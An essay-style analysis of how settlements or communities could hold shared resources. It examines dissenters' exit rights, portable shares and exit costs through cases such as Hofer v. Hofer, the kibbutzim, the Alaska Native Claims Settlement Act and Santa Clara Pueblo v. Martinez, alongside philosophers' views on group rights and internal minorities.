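A charter can name a government, but people who agree with a charter may later disagree about what it means. Suppose the settlement of 1,000 splits in half, and each half claims to be faithful to the founders. If individuals held the units, each half could leave with 500, but if the settlement holds them, someone has to decide which half is the settlement. UniGov would have to interpret the charter, and so take sides in the sort of dispute the islands were meant to keep out of central politics. A charter could specify how to divide the share after a split, but Alexander doesn't require it to.

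The political philosopher Peter Jones counts something as a group right only if the group holds it as a group, rather than each member holding it separately. A church does not have a group right merely because its members all have freedom of worship. A nation's right to govern itself is a more plausible example, because no citizen could hold it alone.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, Jones distinguishes two conceptions of such rights. On the *corporate* conception, the group itself has moral standing, much as an individual person does. On the *collective* conception, only the members have moral standing, and they hold the right jointly. Their combined interests can justify a right that none of them could claim alone. For example, one villager's attachment to a valley may not be reason enough to stop a dam, but the attachment of 5,000 villagers may be.

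These conceptions put a dissenter in different positions. If the settlement has corporate standing, the 1,000 units belong to it, not to its residents. Its interest in finishing the project may count against hers, and could in principle survive even if every living member stopped caring about the project. If the members hold the right jointly, the settlement has no separate interests to weigh, and the 900 supporters have to justify their plans to the other 100, who are equally joint holders.

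Joint holding gives a dissenting member a better argument, but it doesn't give her a separate share, because being one of a right's joint holders doesn't by itself entitle her to take away a fraction of it. She may not even be a holder. If a shared interest creates the right, the project's supporters can say that only people with that interest hold it and that she merely lives among them. The charter could prevent this by making every founding member a joint holder, whatever that member later thinks of the project.

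The collective conception may also depend on the corporate one. *Group rights and shared interests* argues that members' separate interests cannot ground a right of the group. An interest that belongs irreducibly to the collective could, but anyone who relies on one has already accepted the corporate conception. If this is correct, defenders of community holding must ask whether a group can act and matter in its own right.

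Some philosophers think a settlement can have moral standing. Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, prefers the corporate view of peoples that he finds in John Rawls's work. He complains that Jones and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz treat moral individualism almost as religious dogma. He is right that it needs an argument. But even if the settlement has moral standing, so does the dissenter, and nothing in the corporate view makes the settlement's claims outweigh hers. She needs to know the content and limits of the settlement's claims.

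### Who controls UniGov

EverythingWrongWithSSC also asks who would volunteer for UniGov's military, who would command it and what would check the people in charge. Alexander imagines that citizens would be intensely patriotic about the archipelago and mostly happy to pay its taxes. The critic calls this taxation without representation, and notes that the sentence about happy taxpayers is followed by one that begins "In my fantasy".

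This criticism seems fair. Alexander describes UniGov's duties in some detail but gives it no elections or courts. The role-playing game had more of a constitution, but he gave himself absolute power and the players elected only a figurehead. The game faded after a year or so, mostly because several important players left, but he admits that he had also tried to shape the story more than some people liked. A hobby project is weak evidence about government, but this one shows that even a well-meaning founder can find it hard to leave other people's communities alone.

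Goertzel suggests that a benevolent superhuman AI might serve as the central government. This would remove the need to find soldiers and officials, but it would not settle who decides what the AI enforces. He also notes that in a world with such an AI, the Meta-society makes sense only if the AI chooses to respect it.

### Trying the idea without islands

The critic's most general complaint is that Archipelago has no bearing on real politics, because a wizard has removed the shortage of land. The critic argues that compulsory dog training would make sense if all dogs were seven feet tall, but that nothing follows from this about real dogs. Other LessWrong users replied that no model fully matches the real world, and that a good one helps people notice things that matter. One suggested using Archipelago to think about whether a change such as the secession of Texas or California would be a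 step in the right direction.

The critic's objection is reasonable for politics in 2014, and Alexander agrees that the islands are not a practical solution. He also doubts that many people would use a right to leave. But the objection is weaker against proposals for dividing space, where there might be a vast amount of unclaimed territory. The critic also suspects that islands could become a convenient place for the powerful to send people whose labour nobody needs any more, and this concern may apply better to space than the first objection does.

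Even without a new frontier, Alexander would like societies to become slightly more like the archipelago. His example is a conservative Christian law school in Canada that forbade students to have sex before marriage. The province was trying to deny it accreditation, arguing that the rule was homophobic. He thinks the school should exist, since people who dislike it can go to one of dozens of others, and that gay students should be free to set up their own. He also hopes people will increasingly live within subcultures, which the internet lets them join without moving.

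People in the rationalist community, a loose network that grew up around LessWrong, have tried this on a much smaller scale. The idea is that anyone who runs an event or a website can set a clear standard for it instead of arguing over one standard for the whole community. People can belong to several groups at once, and the groups can learn from each other's experiments. One organiser required people to commit firmly to attending an event or stay away. Some who cared about rules stayed away because they could not promise to come, while others came anyway because they ignored the rule or had never heard of it. The organiser later asked people to estimate how likely they were to attend, which worked better.

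Forty-five people came to that event, but only after two months of promotion and several blog posts. A later attempt to start an event with different standards failed to attract enough interest. So a new community can struggle to find enough members even when it needs no land and asks for only a day of people's time. We can learn much less about authority from the experiment, because someone who dislikes the rules at a meeting loses an evening, and nobody there controls her home.

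### Value systems as holders

A proposal called "stratified utopia" divides the cosmos among value systems instead of people or communities. It relies on a difference between what its proposer calls mundane and exotic values. Mundane values, such as having parties, raising children and winning the admiration of one's peers, mostly concern life on or near Earth and do not require much space. An exotic value, such as maximising total wellbeing, can be pursued across as many galaxies as are available, and their location matters little.

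Suppose the mundane side values all the nearby resources at 100 points and all the distant ones at 1, while the exotic side values them the other way round. If they split everything equally, each gets 50.5 points: 50 from the resources it prefers and half a point from the rest. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100. One person may hold both kinds of value, so she could favour this division even if no other party were involved.

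The result is a series of shells around Earth. The innermost is today's world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. In the next shells out, people live for centuries, and beyond those they have mechanical bodies or live in simulations. The outermost shell may contain no conscious beings, only matter arranged to satisfy a very abstract ideal. The proposer gives this arrangement roughly a 5% chance, found by multiplying four guesses: 75% that resources will go to those who want them most, 50% that mundane and exotic values will have comparable weight, 45% that holders of the two kinds of values will keep wanting different resources, and 30% that the division will last.

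A critic replies that some people's ideals are incompatible no matter how far apart they live. One person sees wild nature as a pit of suffering, while another thinks life in an environment managed entirely by AI would be torture. The proposer answers that people who want to abolish suffering in nature usually care about its total quantity, and so would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. This answer seems too quick, because a person can want most of the galaxies and still object to what happens on Earth. The proposer concedes that some conflicts over particular places would remain, such as the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where one group would mourn if a new temple never replaced the mosque and another would mourn if it did.

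Someone also has to interpret what a value such as "tradition" requires in the innermost shell, and the people living there may disagree with the interpretation. They would have little to compare it with, because the proposal includes "firewalls" that stop information from the outer shells reaching the inner ones. The proposer admits that people in the inner shells would lead worse lives by most standards of welfare and would not know it. To reduce the injustice, the proposal could let them move outward when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection. Until then, a dissenter in the innermost shell would not know that there was anywhere else to go.

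## What a member may take when leaving

Much of the difference between individuals and communities as holders of shares depends on what members may take when they leave. Suppose the settlement of 1,000 holds its resources as a single share, but its charter lets anyone who leaves take a full unit. The project's supporters are then in nearly the same position as if every settler held her own unit, because they have to keep people willing to contribute. Now suppose individuals hold the units but have all signed contracts placing those units permanently in a common fund. A settler who changes her mind is then no better off than a member of a community that owns everything.

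A member's *portable share* is the part of the community's resources that she may take when she leaves. If it is zero, the community holds its share in the strictest sense. If it is a full unit, the arrangement comes close to individual holding with pooling, except that a member has to move out to get her unit. An individual holder who has signed nothing can keep hers out of the project and still live beside her friends.

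### When it pays to leave

A simple condition helps to compare different rules. A member leaves if

r + m > b + c

where r is her portable share and m is support from outside, whether it comes from relatives, an employer or a public fund. The value of her life inside is b, meaning the resources she would need elsewhere to live as well as she does now. An *exit cost* is whatever a person loses or must bear by leaving, and c is the exit cost that the other terms don't already count, such as transport and the trouble of starting again. All four are in units of resources.

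Suppose that for each of the 100 dissenters b is 0.4 and c is 0.2. They leave if r + m is more than 0.6. The project still needs 950 units.

| r | m | Dissenters | Units left in the settlement | Units per remaining member | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | stay | 1,000 | 1.00 | goes ahead |
| 1 | 0 | leave | 900 | 1.00 | fails, 50 units short |
| 0 | 0.7 | leave | 1,000 | 1.11 | goes ahead |
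| 0.5 | 0.2 | leave | 950 | 1.06 | goes ahead, with nothing to spare |

In the first case the dissenters are unhappy but stay, so anyone who judged the settlement by how many people left would think it was doing well.

In the second case, the dissenters' departure ruins the project, so its supporters have a strong reason to make them an offer before they leave. To keep them, the supporters have to raise b from 0.4 to 0.8. If each unit they spend on the dissenters raises b by one unit, this takes 40 units, and the settlement has 50 left after funding the project. They might also raise b without spending anything, by relaxing an unpopular rule. A portable share can therefore improve the lives of people who never use it. Unfortunately, the supporters could also keep the dissenters by raising c from 0.2 to 0.6, for example by making it slow and humiliating to get permission to leave.

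The third case is the worst because outside aid can reward the majority for mistreating dissenters. Outsiders pay for the dissenters' new lives and the settlement keeps their units, so everyone who remains is richer. If outsiders offered only 0.5, the dissenters would stay, but the majority could drive them out by making their lives bad enough to push b below 0.3. A portable share of 0.5 weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, since the remaining members still end up with 1.06 units each. Only a portable share of a full unit removes it, and the project fails under that rule.

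The fourth case works because outsiders provide part of what each dissenter needs to leave. Each needs more than 0.6 units, but with 100 people leaving, the project survives only if each takes a portable share of 0.5 or less, so each needs more than 0.1 from outsiders. Without that support, the dissenters would have to take the full amount from the settlement, leaving it with less than 940 units, and no value of r would both let them leave and save the project. Who should provide the support is a separate question.

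The condition uses the same values for every dissenter, though one may have children in the settlement's school and another may have been preparing to leave for years. It also ignores that when the first few members leave, the others lose friends, which lowers b and may lead more people to leave. It assumes that a member knows what life outside is like and can put a figure on everything she would lose, including her family. And it counts the resources that members take but not the loss of the members themselves. If the only surgeon leaves with nothing, the settlement may suffer more than if a dozen others each take a full unit.

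A rule of one unit per leaver also ignores how long someone has belonged. A person could arrive with nothing, stay for a year and leave with a full share. The settlement could let the portable share grow with each year of membership, but young dissenters would then have very little to take.

### Hofer v. Hofer

Some real communities let departing members take nothing. The Hutterites are Anabaptist Christians who live in farming colonies and own everything in common. The Interlake Colony in Manitoba expelled some members after they joined the Radio Church of God, and they sued for a share of its assets. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsions and refused to divide the assets into an equal share for each member (Alvin Esau, *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*).

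Justice Ritchie, writing for the majority, accepted that the colony was a prosperous farm, but he regarded it as an arm of the church and not as any kind of partnership known to the law, so its members had no claim to its profits. Justice Pigeon dissented. He thought that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church may not make rules that in effect take this freedom away.

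The Court of Appeal's *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), a tax case about Hutterites in Alberta, reproduces the founding terms of one colony there. Everything a member owns when she joins or inherits later belongs to the colony. She works without wages. If she leaves or the colony expels her, she takes nothing, not even what she brought. The tax authorities had assessed members as if each had earned an equal portion of the colony's profits. The court relied on *Hofer* to reject this, and held that their income was only the value of their keep, such as food, lodging and medical care. Members therefore owned no share of the profits for tax purposes, which was consistent with their leaving with nothing.

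Esau points out that much more is at stake in these cases than in most disputes over church property. People who lose a dispute over a parish church still have their own homes, but a Hutterite who loses her place in the colony has only her skills, unless the colony chooses to give her something.

Fair procedure does not ensure that expelled members receive anything. In 1992 the Supreme Court cancelled the expulsion of several members of another Manitoba colony, Lakeside, because the colony had not given them adequate notice. The colony then gave proper notice and expelled them again. A Manitoba court upheld the new expulsions, and the former members, who had lived there all their lives, received nothing.

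There is a reasonable case for the rule. A colony might not be able to keep farming if each departing member could demand a share of the land and machinery, and Hutterites accept the terms when they join the church as adults. The legal philosopher Leslie Green's *Rights of Exit* (1998) cites *Hofer* as a decision that protected the group's religious autonomy. But the plaintiffs in *Hofer* did not choose to leave. The remaining members expelled them and kept the property. Esau describes religious and disciplinary grounds for the expulsions, not financial ones, but the same rule would also reward a colony that expelled members for financial gain.

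One compromise would give nothing to people who leave by choice and a pro rata share to people the community expels. A community could avoid paying by making a member so miserable that she resigned, as some employers do with staff they would have to pay to dismiss. Somebody would have to decide whether she had really left voluntarily.

### Does forfeiting a share keep people in?

The Israeli kibbutzim provide better evidence than court cases, which don't show how many people stay because they can't afford to lose everything. Kibbutzim are voluntary communities, mostly founded in the 1930s and 1940s, that for decades divided their income equally among members. Members did not own even their houses. The economist Ran Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that a person who left could take her brain, but not her house or her share of the swimming pool.

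*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2007) treats the kibbutz as insurance. Young people join before they know how much they will be able to earn, and each contributes wealth of K. Later, half turn out to be high earners and half low earners. Suppose high earners can earn 3 and low earners 1, inside or outside the kibbutz. If the kibbutz divides everything equally, each member gets the average income of 2 plus K. A high earner who leaves gets 3 but loses K, so she stays only if K is at least 1. In general, each member's share of the common wealth must be at least half the gap between high and low earnings. Otherwise, high earners will leave unless the kibbutz pays them more.

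Abramitzky does not include a full portable share in this model, but if members had one, a high earner would compare 3 + K outside with 2 + K inside. K cancels, so she would leave however rich the kibbutz was, and the low earners would lose their insurance. Locking members in can therefore serve a decent purpose, at the expense of those who would earn the most outside.

Abramitzky tested his model using a financial crisis. The kibbutzim had borrowed heavily, and in 1985 the government's campaign against inflation left many of them with large debts. How badly each suffered depended largely on luck, such as when it had taken out its loans. New regulation then ended the kibbutzim's mutual debt guarantees, so communities with very similar living standards suddenly had different amounts of wealth.

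He collected data on 184 kibbutzim, about 70% of the total. Wealthier ones were more likely to keep dividing income equally, and they lost fewer people. A rise of one standard deviation in his wealth index raised the predicted probability of full equality from 13.6% to 25.8%. While all the kibbutzim still practised equal sharing, a credit rating one step higher was associated with an exit rate 0.57 percentage points lower with controls for characteristics such as size and average age, and 0.89 points lower without them. The proportion of members voting for socialist parties, one of his measures of ideology, did not predict exit rates.

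As the model predicts, more educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. Abramitzky used a 4% sample of the population whose census records officials had linked between 1983 and 1995, when more than a fifth of kibbutz members left. Having at least a high-school education raised the probability of leaving by 9.8 percentage points, and a highly skilled occupation raised it by over 8. In *The effect of redistribution on migration*, Abramitzky (2009) reports that leavers were also more skilled than other migrants from the countryside.

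These results fit the idea that people stay when they have more to lose, but they don't directly test the effect of the portable share. That share was zero in every kibbutz, so Abramitzky could only compare people who would forfeit a lot with people who would forfeit less. People may also stay in a rich kibbutz because it is a more pleasant place to live. And a community gets poorer when it loses its best earners, so departures could have caused some of the differences in wealth, though this is less of a worry because luck played a part in the crisis.

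A Mexican reform comes closer to changing the rule itself. Many farmers in the *ejidos*, rural communities that held land under Mexico's agrarian reform, could keep their plots only if they kept using them. Between 1993 and 2006 the government gave 3.6 million farmers ownership certificates, covering about half the country's agricultural land. A certified household could keep its land even if one of its members stopped working on it. Gonzalez-Navarro and colleagues' *Certified migrate*, an early version of the research, explains that the programme reached different places at different times, so its effect could be separated from general trends in migration.

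*Delinking Land Rights from Land Use* (de Janvry, Emerick and colleagues, 2015) examines what happened once people no longer had to farm land to keep it. Households with certificates were 28% more likely (in relative terms, not percentage points) to have a member who had migrated. The threat of losing land had evidently been keeping some people at home. Most of those who left were probably looking for better work, not escaping oppression, and often only one member of a household left, so the figure doesn't show how many dissenters a similar change would free.

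The amount of land under cultivation hardly changed, because other farmers took over land and combined it into larger farms. So a member who leaves the settlement of 1,000 can have a secure claim even if the resource stays there and somebody else uses it.

### Keeping a claim without taking the land

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 is a large example of such a mixed design, in which corporations hold the land and individuals hold stock in the corporations. Congress extinguished Alaska Natives' claims to land across the state and in return provided about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion, mostly through new corporations, including 12 regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations. Alaska Natives alive when the Act became law could enrol, and each typically received 100 shares in a regional corporation, often with shares in a village corporation as well.

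A stockholder who moves to Seattle keeps her stock and any dividends it pays. She gets the dividends whether she stays or leaves, so they cancel out of the exit condition, and leaving brings her no financial penalty or bonus. The land also stays in one piece, unlike the reservations that the Dawes Act divided into parcels.

But she can't use her stake to start a new life. She has no right to take her fraction of the forest with her, and she generally can't sell her stock. Congress originally banned sales for 20 years, and in 1987 it extended the ban until a corporation's stockholders vote to lift it. The ban protects Native ownership from outside buyers, but it also means that a stockholder who opposes her corporation's logging has only a small vote and can't withdraw the capital that helps fund it.

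In the settlement, a similar rule would leave all 1,000 units in place, so the project would survive, and each of the 100 dissenters would get a thousandth of whatever income the units produced. The dissenters might live quite well on the dividends from a mine, but a cathedral would produce no income to share. The majority would also decide how much to pay out, and could put every surplus back into the project.

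The Act also excluded people born later. A child born in 1972 got no stock unless a relative gave or left her some. The 1987 amendments let corporations issue new stock to such people if existing stockholders agree, and several corporations have done so. Issuing new stock reduces each existing stockholder's share. If the settlement's 1,000 founders gave equal stock to 500 young people, each founder's claim would fall from 1/1,000 of the total to 1/1,500. If they refused, the settlement would gradually fill with residents who owned none of it, while founders who had moved away, and later their heirs, still voted on what happened there.

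### Charging people who leave

A community could also require a departing member to pay. Alexander considers this in the archipelago essay, as reproduced in Slate Star Codex Abridged. Suppose one island taxes its people heavily to give children an excellent education. Parents could move there, have their children educated and then go back to a low-tax island before they had paid for the education of other people's children. His first remedy is for UniGov, the islands' central government, to tax such people more in their new homes and send the money to the island they left.

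He recognizes that a lesbian who had escaped from a conservative Christian island would be paying the people who oppressed her. So he suggests that leavers might pay the extra tax to UniGov instead, purely to discourage what he calls malicious movement.

That spares her the insult, but the island that paid for the schools gets nothing back. The tax then only deters people from leaving, and it deters dissenters as much as freeloaders unless UniGov can tell them apart. In the settlement's fourth case, where r is 0.5 and m is 0.2, the dissenters pass the threshold by only 0.1, so an exit tax of 0.1 units or more would keep them all from leaving.

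The worry behind the tax is serious, because kibbutzim offered children 14 years of education at the community's expense, and educated members were the most likely to leave. Charging leavers for unpaid costs would probably be fairer than judging their motives. A leaver might owe the value of what she had received, minus what she had contributed, and repay it only when she could afford to. A woman who had worked in the settlement for 30 years would usually owe nothing. An outside authority would still have to check the accounts, because a community that wanted to keep its members could inflate their debts by charging for things like meals and sermons.

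A portable share that grows with years of membership would avoid the need for bills, but it would protect people least at the age when they most often leave. Abramitzky found that people who left kibbutzim were typically between 20 and 40, and that very few left after 45.

### Leaving as a group

Half a unit may be worth less to a person leaving alone than to one of 100 people leaving together, but the exit condition treats it as worth the same to both. Suppose a new settlement needs 30 units for power and medical care, however many people live there. A lone dissenter with half a unit can't found one. All 100 have 50 units, enough to build one and keep 20. If they split into the monastery and casino groups, the 60 monks have exactly the 30 units they need, but the 40 gamblers have only 20.

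A group that leaves with part of the endowment is doing something close to seceding, because secessionists, unlike ordinary emigrants, want to take the land with them. *Rights of Exit* notes that Locke thought a landowner who had only tacitly consented to a government could join another commonwealth, or help to start one in empty territory, once he had given up his land.

*Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?* (Webb 2006) sets out several views of when a group may secede from a state. "Just-cause" theories, associated with the philosopher Allen Buchanan, treat secession as a last resort for groups that have suffered a serious injustice. Nationalist theories give the right to nations. "Plebiscitary" theories are more permissive, and let the majority in any part of a state's territory form its own state even if most people in the whole state object. Harry Beran defends this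 view by arguing that political association should be voluntary, so borders are just only if they reflect who is willing to live with whom. Christopher Wellman bases it on the value of self-determination, but requires the new state to be able to perform the functions of a state and to be no less just or democratic than the old one.

Under Beran's theory, the settlement's dissenters may leave simply because they want to, whereas a just-cause theory requires them to show that the majority has wronged them. The project's supporters can reply that losing a vote is not an injustice. Even under Beran's theory, the dissenters may not have a right to leave, because a plebiscitary right belongs to a majority within some piece of territory. If the 100 dissenters live scattered among the other 900, they have no majority anywhere. This obstacle could be smaller in space, since a settlement can divide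 energy or raw materials without drawing a border through anyone's neighbourhood.

A right to secede also doesn't settle how much a group may take. A just-cause theorist could vary the amount, giving a full unit to each person the majority had oppressed and half a unit to each person who simply wanted a different life. This would avoid rewarding oppression, but a court would have to decide who had oppressed whom, and each side would stand to gain or lose 50 units.

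In the 1990s a dispute over whether a senior Hutterite elder had lost his office divided Manitoba's roughly 100 colonies into two groups of nearly equal size. Some colonies were themselves divided, and the factions sued each other for control of the assets. Eventually the leaders of the two groups agreed to divide the assets pro rata at the colonies still in litigation, even though Hutterites gave nothing to individuals who left. The size of the factions may explain this, since each side claimed to be the true church and neither could easily dismiss the other as a few people who had left.

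Without such an agreement, Canadian law would probably have given everything to one side. Esau explains that courts there identify the terms of the trust under which a church holds its property, and may award all of it to the faction that keeps to those terms. One nineteenth-century Ontario judge suggested that a congregation that had switched denominations could not keep its property against even one member who remained faithful to the original trust. In 1884 another judge awarded a Quaker meeting's property to a small group of traditionalists because the majority had adopted a revised discipline, but an appeal court reversed him the next year. If the settlement's charter dedicated its resources to some older purpose and the 900 had abandoned that purpose, a court that followed this approach strictly could give the 100 dissenters all 1,000 units. American courts declined to consider two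 cases arising from the Hutterite split because they would have had to decide a religious dispute, which presumably helps whichever faction already controls the property.

Esau suggests a different default, which is to divide the property pro rata after a schism when a church's documents don't say what should happen. He admits that a schism is hard to distinguish from a justified expulsion or a change of religion. The distinction would matter a great deal in the settlement, because if 100 dissenters counted as a schism and 10 did not, the majority would have a good reason to expel people early, in small groups.

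Some seceding groups want less freedom for their members. Webb argues that if the right to secede rests on self-determination, illiberal groups may have it too. If it rests on individual autonomy and equality, it will generally not cover secession from a state that already respects those values. He sees a choice between limiting the right to groups trapped in illiberal states and accepting that it includes a right to found a state whose citizens have unequal rights in everything except the right to leave.

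Even that remaining right could lose much of its value. Suppose the 100 dissenters leave with half a unit each and found a strict religious settlement, which keeps the old rule that a leaver may take half of an average member's holding. A woman who loses her faith there can take only 0.25 units. If outsiders again offer 0.2, she would have 0.45 units after leaving. She will stay if the value of her life inside plus the cost of leaving is again 0.6.

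## Community authority and the oppression of internal minorities

If the woman in the strict religious settlement stays, she has to live under its rules. Her neighbours can build a common life around their faith only because they can make and enforce rules, and that power also lets them forbid her to marry an outsider. They can't exempt her and still keep that power, because rules need enforcing only against people who would otherwise break them.

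Many people would like to accept all three of these claims:

1. A community may make and enforce rules that express its values, and outsiders may not overrule it.
2. Everyone has certain basic liberties, and if her community takes them away, outsiders may step in to restore them.
3. Some communities' values require rules that take basic liberties away from some members.

If the third claim is true, the first two contradict each other in those communities, because together they imply that outsiders both may and may not overrule the rules. The third claim is factual and hard to deny, so philosophers have mostly argued about how to weaken the other two. A right to leave removes the contradiction only if the second claim protects no liberty other than leaving.

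### *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*

In 1939 the council of the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in northern New Mexico, passed an ordinance that granted membership to the children of men who married outside the tribe but denied it to the children of women who did so. Outsiders could never become members, so a husband could not solve the problem by joining.

Two years later Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man. Their children grew up on the reservation and still lived there as adults. A trial court found that their daughter Audrey and others like her spoke the tribe's language, took part in its life and were culturally Santa Claran for all practical purposes. But the Martinez children could not vote in tribal elections, and when their mother died they would have no right to inherit her home or even to remain on the reservation.

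After failing to persuade the tribe to change the ordinance, mother and daughter sued. Their case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978). They relied on the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which barred tribes from denying anyone the equal protection of their laws. The trial judge upheld the ordinance because he thought the people of Santa Clara should decide which traditional values to preserve. An appeals court reversed him, partly because the ordinance was recent and poorly identified who was Santa Claran in culture and feeling.

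The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Pueblo without deciding whether the ordinance violated the Act. Justice Marshall's majority opinion held that the tribe was immune from suit and that the Act did not authorise a suit against its governor. The only federal remedy Congress had provided was habeas corpus, which lets people challenge their detention. Anyone with a different complaint had to use the tribe's own institutions unless Congress changed the law. At Santa Clara, the tribal council that had passed the ordinance also held judicial authority, so Martinez could enforce her right to equal protection only by asking the body she accused of violating it.

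A right of exit would not have helped Audrey Martinez, who was free to leave but wanted to belong to the place where she already lived.

### Protecting a group without letting it restrict its members

The political philosopher Will Kymlicka tries to keep most of the first two claims by distinguishing *external protections*, which shield a group from outsiders' decisions, from *internal restrictions*, which limit the liberties of the group's own members. He supports many external protections but rejects internal restrictions on basic liberties.

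In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, Kymlicka (1998) explains why equal individual rights may not protect a group. A government can encourage settlers to move into a minority's homeland until they outnumber the minority there, without denying anyone a vote or free speech. The individual right to move freely within a country even helps the settlers. Kymlicka would therefore let a minority reserve land for its own use or make newcomers wait before voting in local elections. He thinks majorities who call such measures illiberal are hypocritical, because they restrict immigration into their own countries for the same reason.

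The same rule can both protect and restrict, as the ban on selling stock in Alaska Native corporations does. The Santa Clara ordinance kept outsiders' children from acquiring claims on communal land, at the expense of women who had married out.

In principle, Kymlicka's view favours Julia Martinez. He says leaders can oppress members of their own group as badly as a majority government can, so self-government should come with institutions that protect individual rights. He also warns that when leaders call human rights foreign to their traditions, they may just be defending their power to define those traditions.

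But Kymlicka understands why tribes don't want the Supreme Court to be that institution. The Court had helped to legitimise the conquest of Native peoples and the loss of their land, and no Native American had sat on it. In *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, the legal scholar Miriam Zucker (2022) reports that Kymlicka would reserve coercion for extreme abuses such as slavery, genocide or mass torture. Otherwise he prefers dialogue, incentives and support for reformers inside the group. He therefore agrees with the second claim about what members are owed, but gives up much of the outside enforcement that was supposed to secure it.

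### Leaving communities alone

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks outsiders should not make a community's independence conditional on its following liberal principles. He argues from toleration and freedom of conscience that nobody should have to live in a way they reject, a principle that protects devout people from liberals as much as doubters from the devout. Some people see little value in personal autonomy, and a government that makes them organise their lives around it is imposing a disputed way of life, much as it would by enforcing prayer.

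Kukathas bases a community's authority on individuals' freedom to associate, so he doesn't need to show that communities have moral standing of their own. On his view, a community's practices are legitimate as long as participants are prepared to go along with them. This position is easier to defend than one that sets the community's interests against a dissenter's. It also avoids giving any central government the job of correcting everyone else's morals, which would be dangerous if that government were mistaken.

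He would, by Zucker's account, tolerate forced marriage and even cruel and unusual punishments as long as people could leave without losing their lives. He resolves the conflict by reducing the liberties in the second claim to little more than the freedom to leave.

His view implies that the Pueblo could choose its members as it liked. This is awkward in Audrey's case because the authority he defends rests on people's willingness to accept it. She lived under the council's rules but could not vote in its elections, and she went to court because she did not accept the rule that excluded her.

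### Who gets to use a group's rights

In her 1997 essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?", the feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued against granting minority cultures special group rights that conflict with sex equality. In practice, a group's rights are exercised by its leaders, who are often men with traditional views. Much of what they want to preserve concerns marriage, divorce, inheritance and the home, so the power to protect a culture can easily become power over women. A good deal of this control happens in private, where formal rights may not help.

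Defenders of group rights sometimes say that people need a secure culture to respect themselves. Okin replies that a person's place within her culture matters at least as much. A girl whose culture teaches her that she is inferior may gain very little self-respect from its survival.

Okin therefore rejects the first claim and wants the state to enforce individual rights against groups. In later work she made an exception for groups that had recently suffered oppression. If women in such a group support an unequal practice, outsiders should take their views seriously, provided that the women are consulted without intimidation and give good reasons. Zucker objects that this treats women as victims until they can persuade liberals otherwise. Under Okin's exception, the women of Santa Clara Pueblo would have to be asked what they thought of the ordinance. The lawsuit shows that Julia Martinez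 objected to it, but not how many other women agreed with her.

Jeff Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, answers that Okin's main examples concern immigrant and religious groups, to whom Kymlicka offers only modest rights, such as exempting Sikhs from motorcycle-helmet laws. He cites a study of young immigrant women at a California high school, whose families restricted them in ways they did not restrict their brothers. Almost all the women expected to give their own daughters more freedom. Spinner-Halev worries more about long-established religious groups with their own schools, camps and social lives, because these institutions separate members from the wider society. His answer helps Kymlicka, but it suggests that dissenters in a distant settlement would fare worse, because the wider society would have even less influence there.

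A reply to Okin in Boston Review points out that liberal states treat religious bodies inconsistently. Hardly anyone objects when a state punishes a priest for assault, or even for a fairly minor libel, but many people think it should not apply sex discrimination laws to churches. The reply argues there is no good principle behind this difference, since freedom from discrimination often matters more than the interests that ordinary laws protect. It proposes weighing the state's reason for acting against the burden on the religion, case by case. This would probably let a church keep some discriminatory practices and make it give up others.

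The same reply explains why outsiders might still worry about a rule that many women accept. One woman's choice to accept a subordinate role can help sustain a custom that harms others. But this reasoning could justify interfering with almost any custom, a weakness it shares with Scott Alexander's Loose Principle of Harm.

Leslie Green (1994), in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, argues that minorities inside a group need rights against it. This follows naturally from the usual case for protecting groups. If the Pueblo deserves protection because other Americans can easily outvote it, the people the Pueblo can outvote seem to deserve protection too.

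But *Martinez* shows that such a right may achieve little without an independent body to enforce it. The Court worried that federal lawsuits would undermine tribal authority and cost poor tribes too much to defend. A tribunal that several tribes set up together might have reduced both problems and still given Martinez somewhere to take her complaint.

### When the reformer is also the oppressor

Spinner-Halev accepts that group autonomy can harm women, but he thinks it can be unjust for a state to impose reform on a group it has oppressed. A government that has mistreated people for generations can't reasonably expect them to trust it just because it now claims to be protecting their daughters. Giving the group a vote may not help, because the majority can outvote it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum finds it hard to see how a group's sad history could justify denying rights to its members.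 Spinner-Halev replies that it doesn't, but that it does affect who may correct the injustice.

He also thinks that forced reform often backfires. Shah Bano, a Muslim woman in India, sued her husband of 44 years for financial support. He divorced her and said that under Muslim law he owed her only three months' support. The Indian Supreme Court ruled that he had to support her until she remarried, offered its own interpretation of the Koran and called for one civil code for all Indians. Many Muslims saw this as an attempt by a Hindu majority to absorb them. After large protests, Parliament passed a law reversing the decision.

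In Egypt, by contrast, a mostly Muslim legislature made divorce easier for women and required men to support their former wives. Some clergy backed the reforms, which met little protest. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the reformers' identity made the difference, but it fits Spinner-Halev's argument.

He does allow outsiders to intervene when a group violates its members' rights to physical security or subsistence, but they should take care not to make matters worse. For Muslim family law in India and Israel, he would let the whole community choose who decides the rules, instead of a few male clergy. He also wants the state to educate women and help them find work, so that they could press for change themselves. He says this does not reform the community's laws. However, it does reform how the community makes them, and the clergy would lose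 power.

On this view, the Supreme Court was right to let the Santa Clara ordinance stand. Spinner-Halev thinks that the United States has little moral authority to tell Native Americans how to run their affairs, and that members whom a tribe treats badly can leave it far more easily than people can leave an oppressive country. He admits that someone who leaves may lose most of her way of life.

### Dividing authority by subject

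Ayelet Shachar, a legal scholar, objects to making a woman choose between accepting all her group's rules and leaving. Family law determines who belongs to a group and distributes rights and property. Shachar proposes that the group control membership and the state regulate parts of the distribution. In a Jewish divorce in Israel, for example, a rabbinical court would decide the terms on which the marriage could end, and the state would deal with the couple's property. She hopes that women with secure property would have more power inside their communities.

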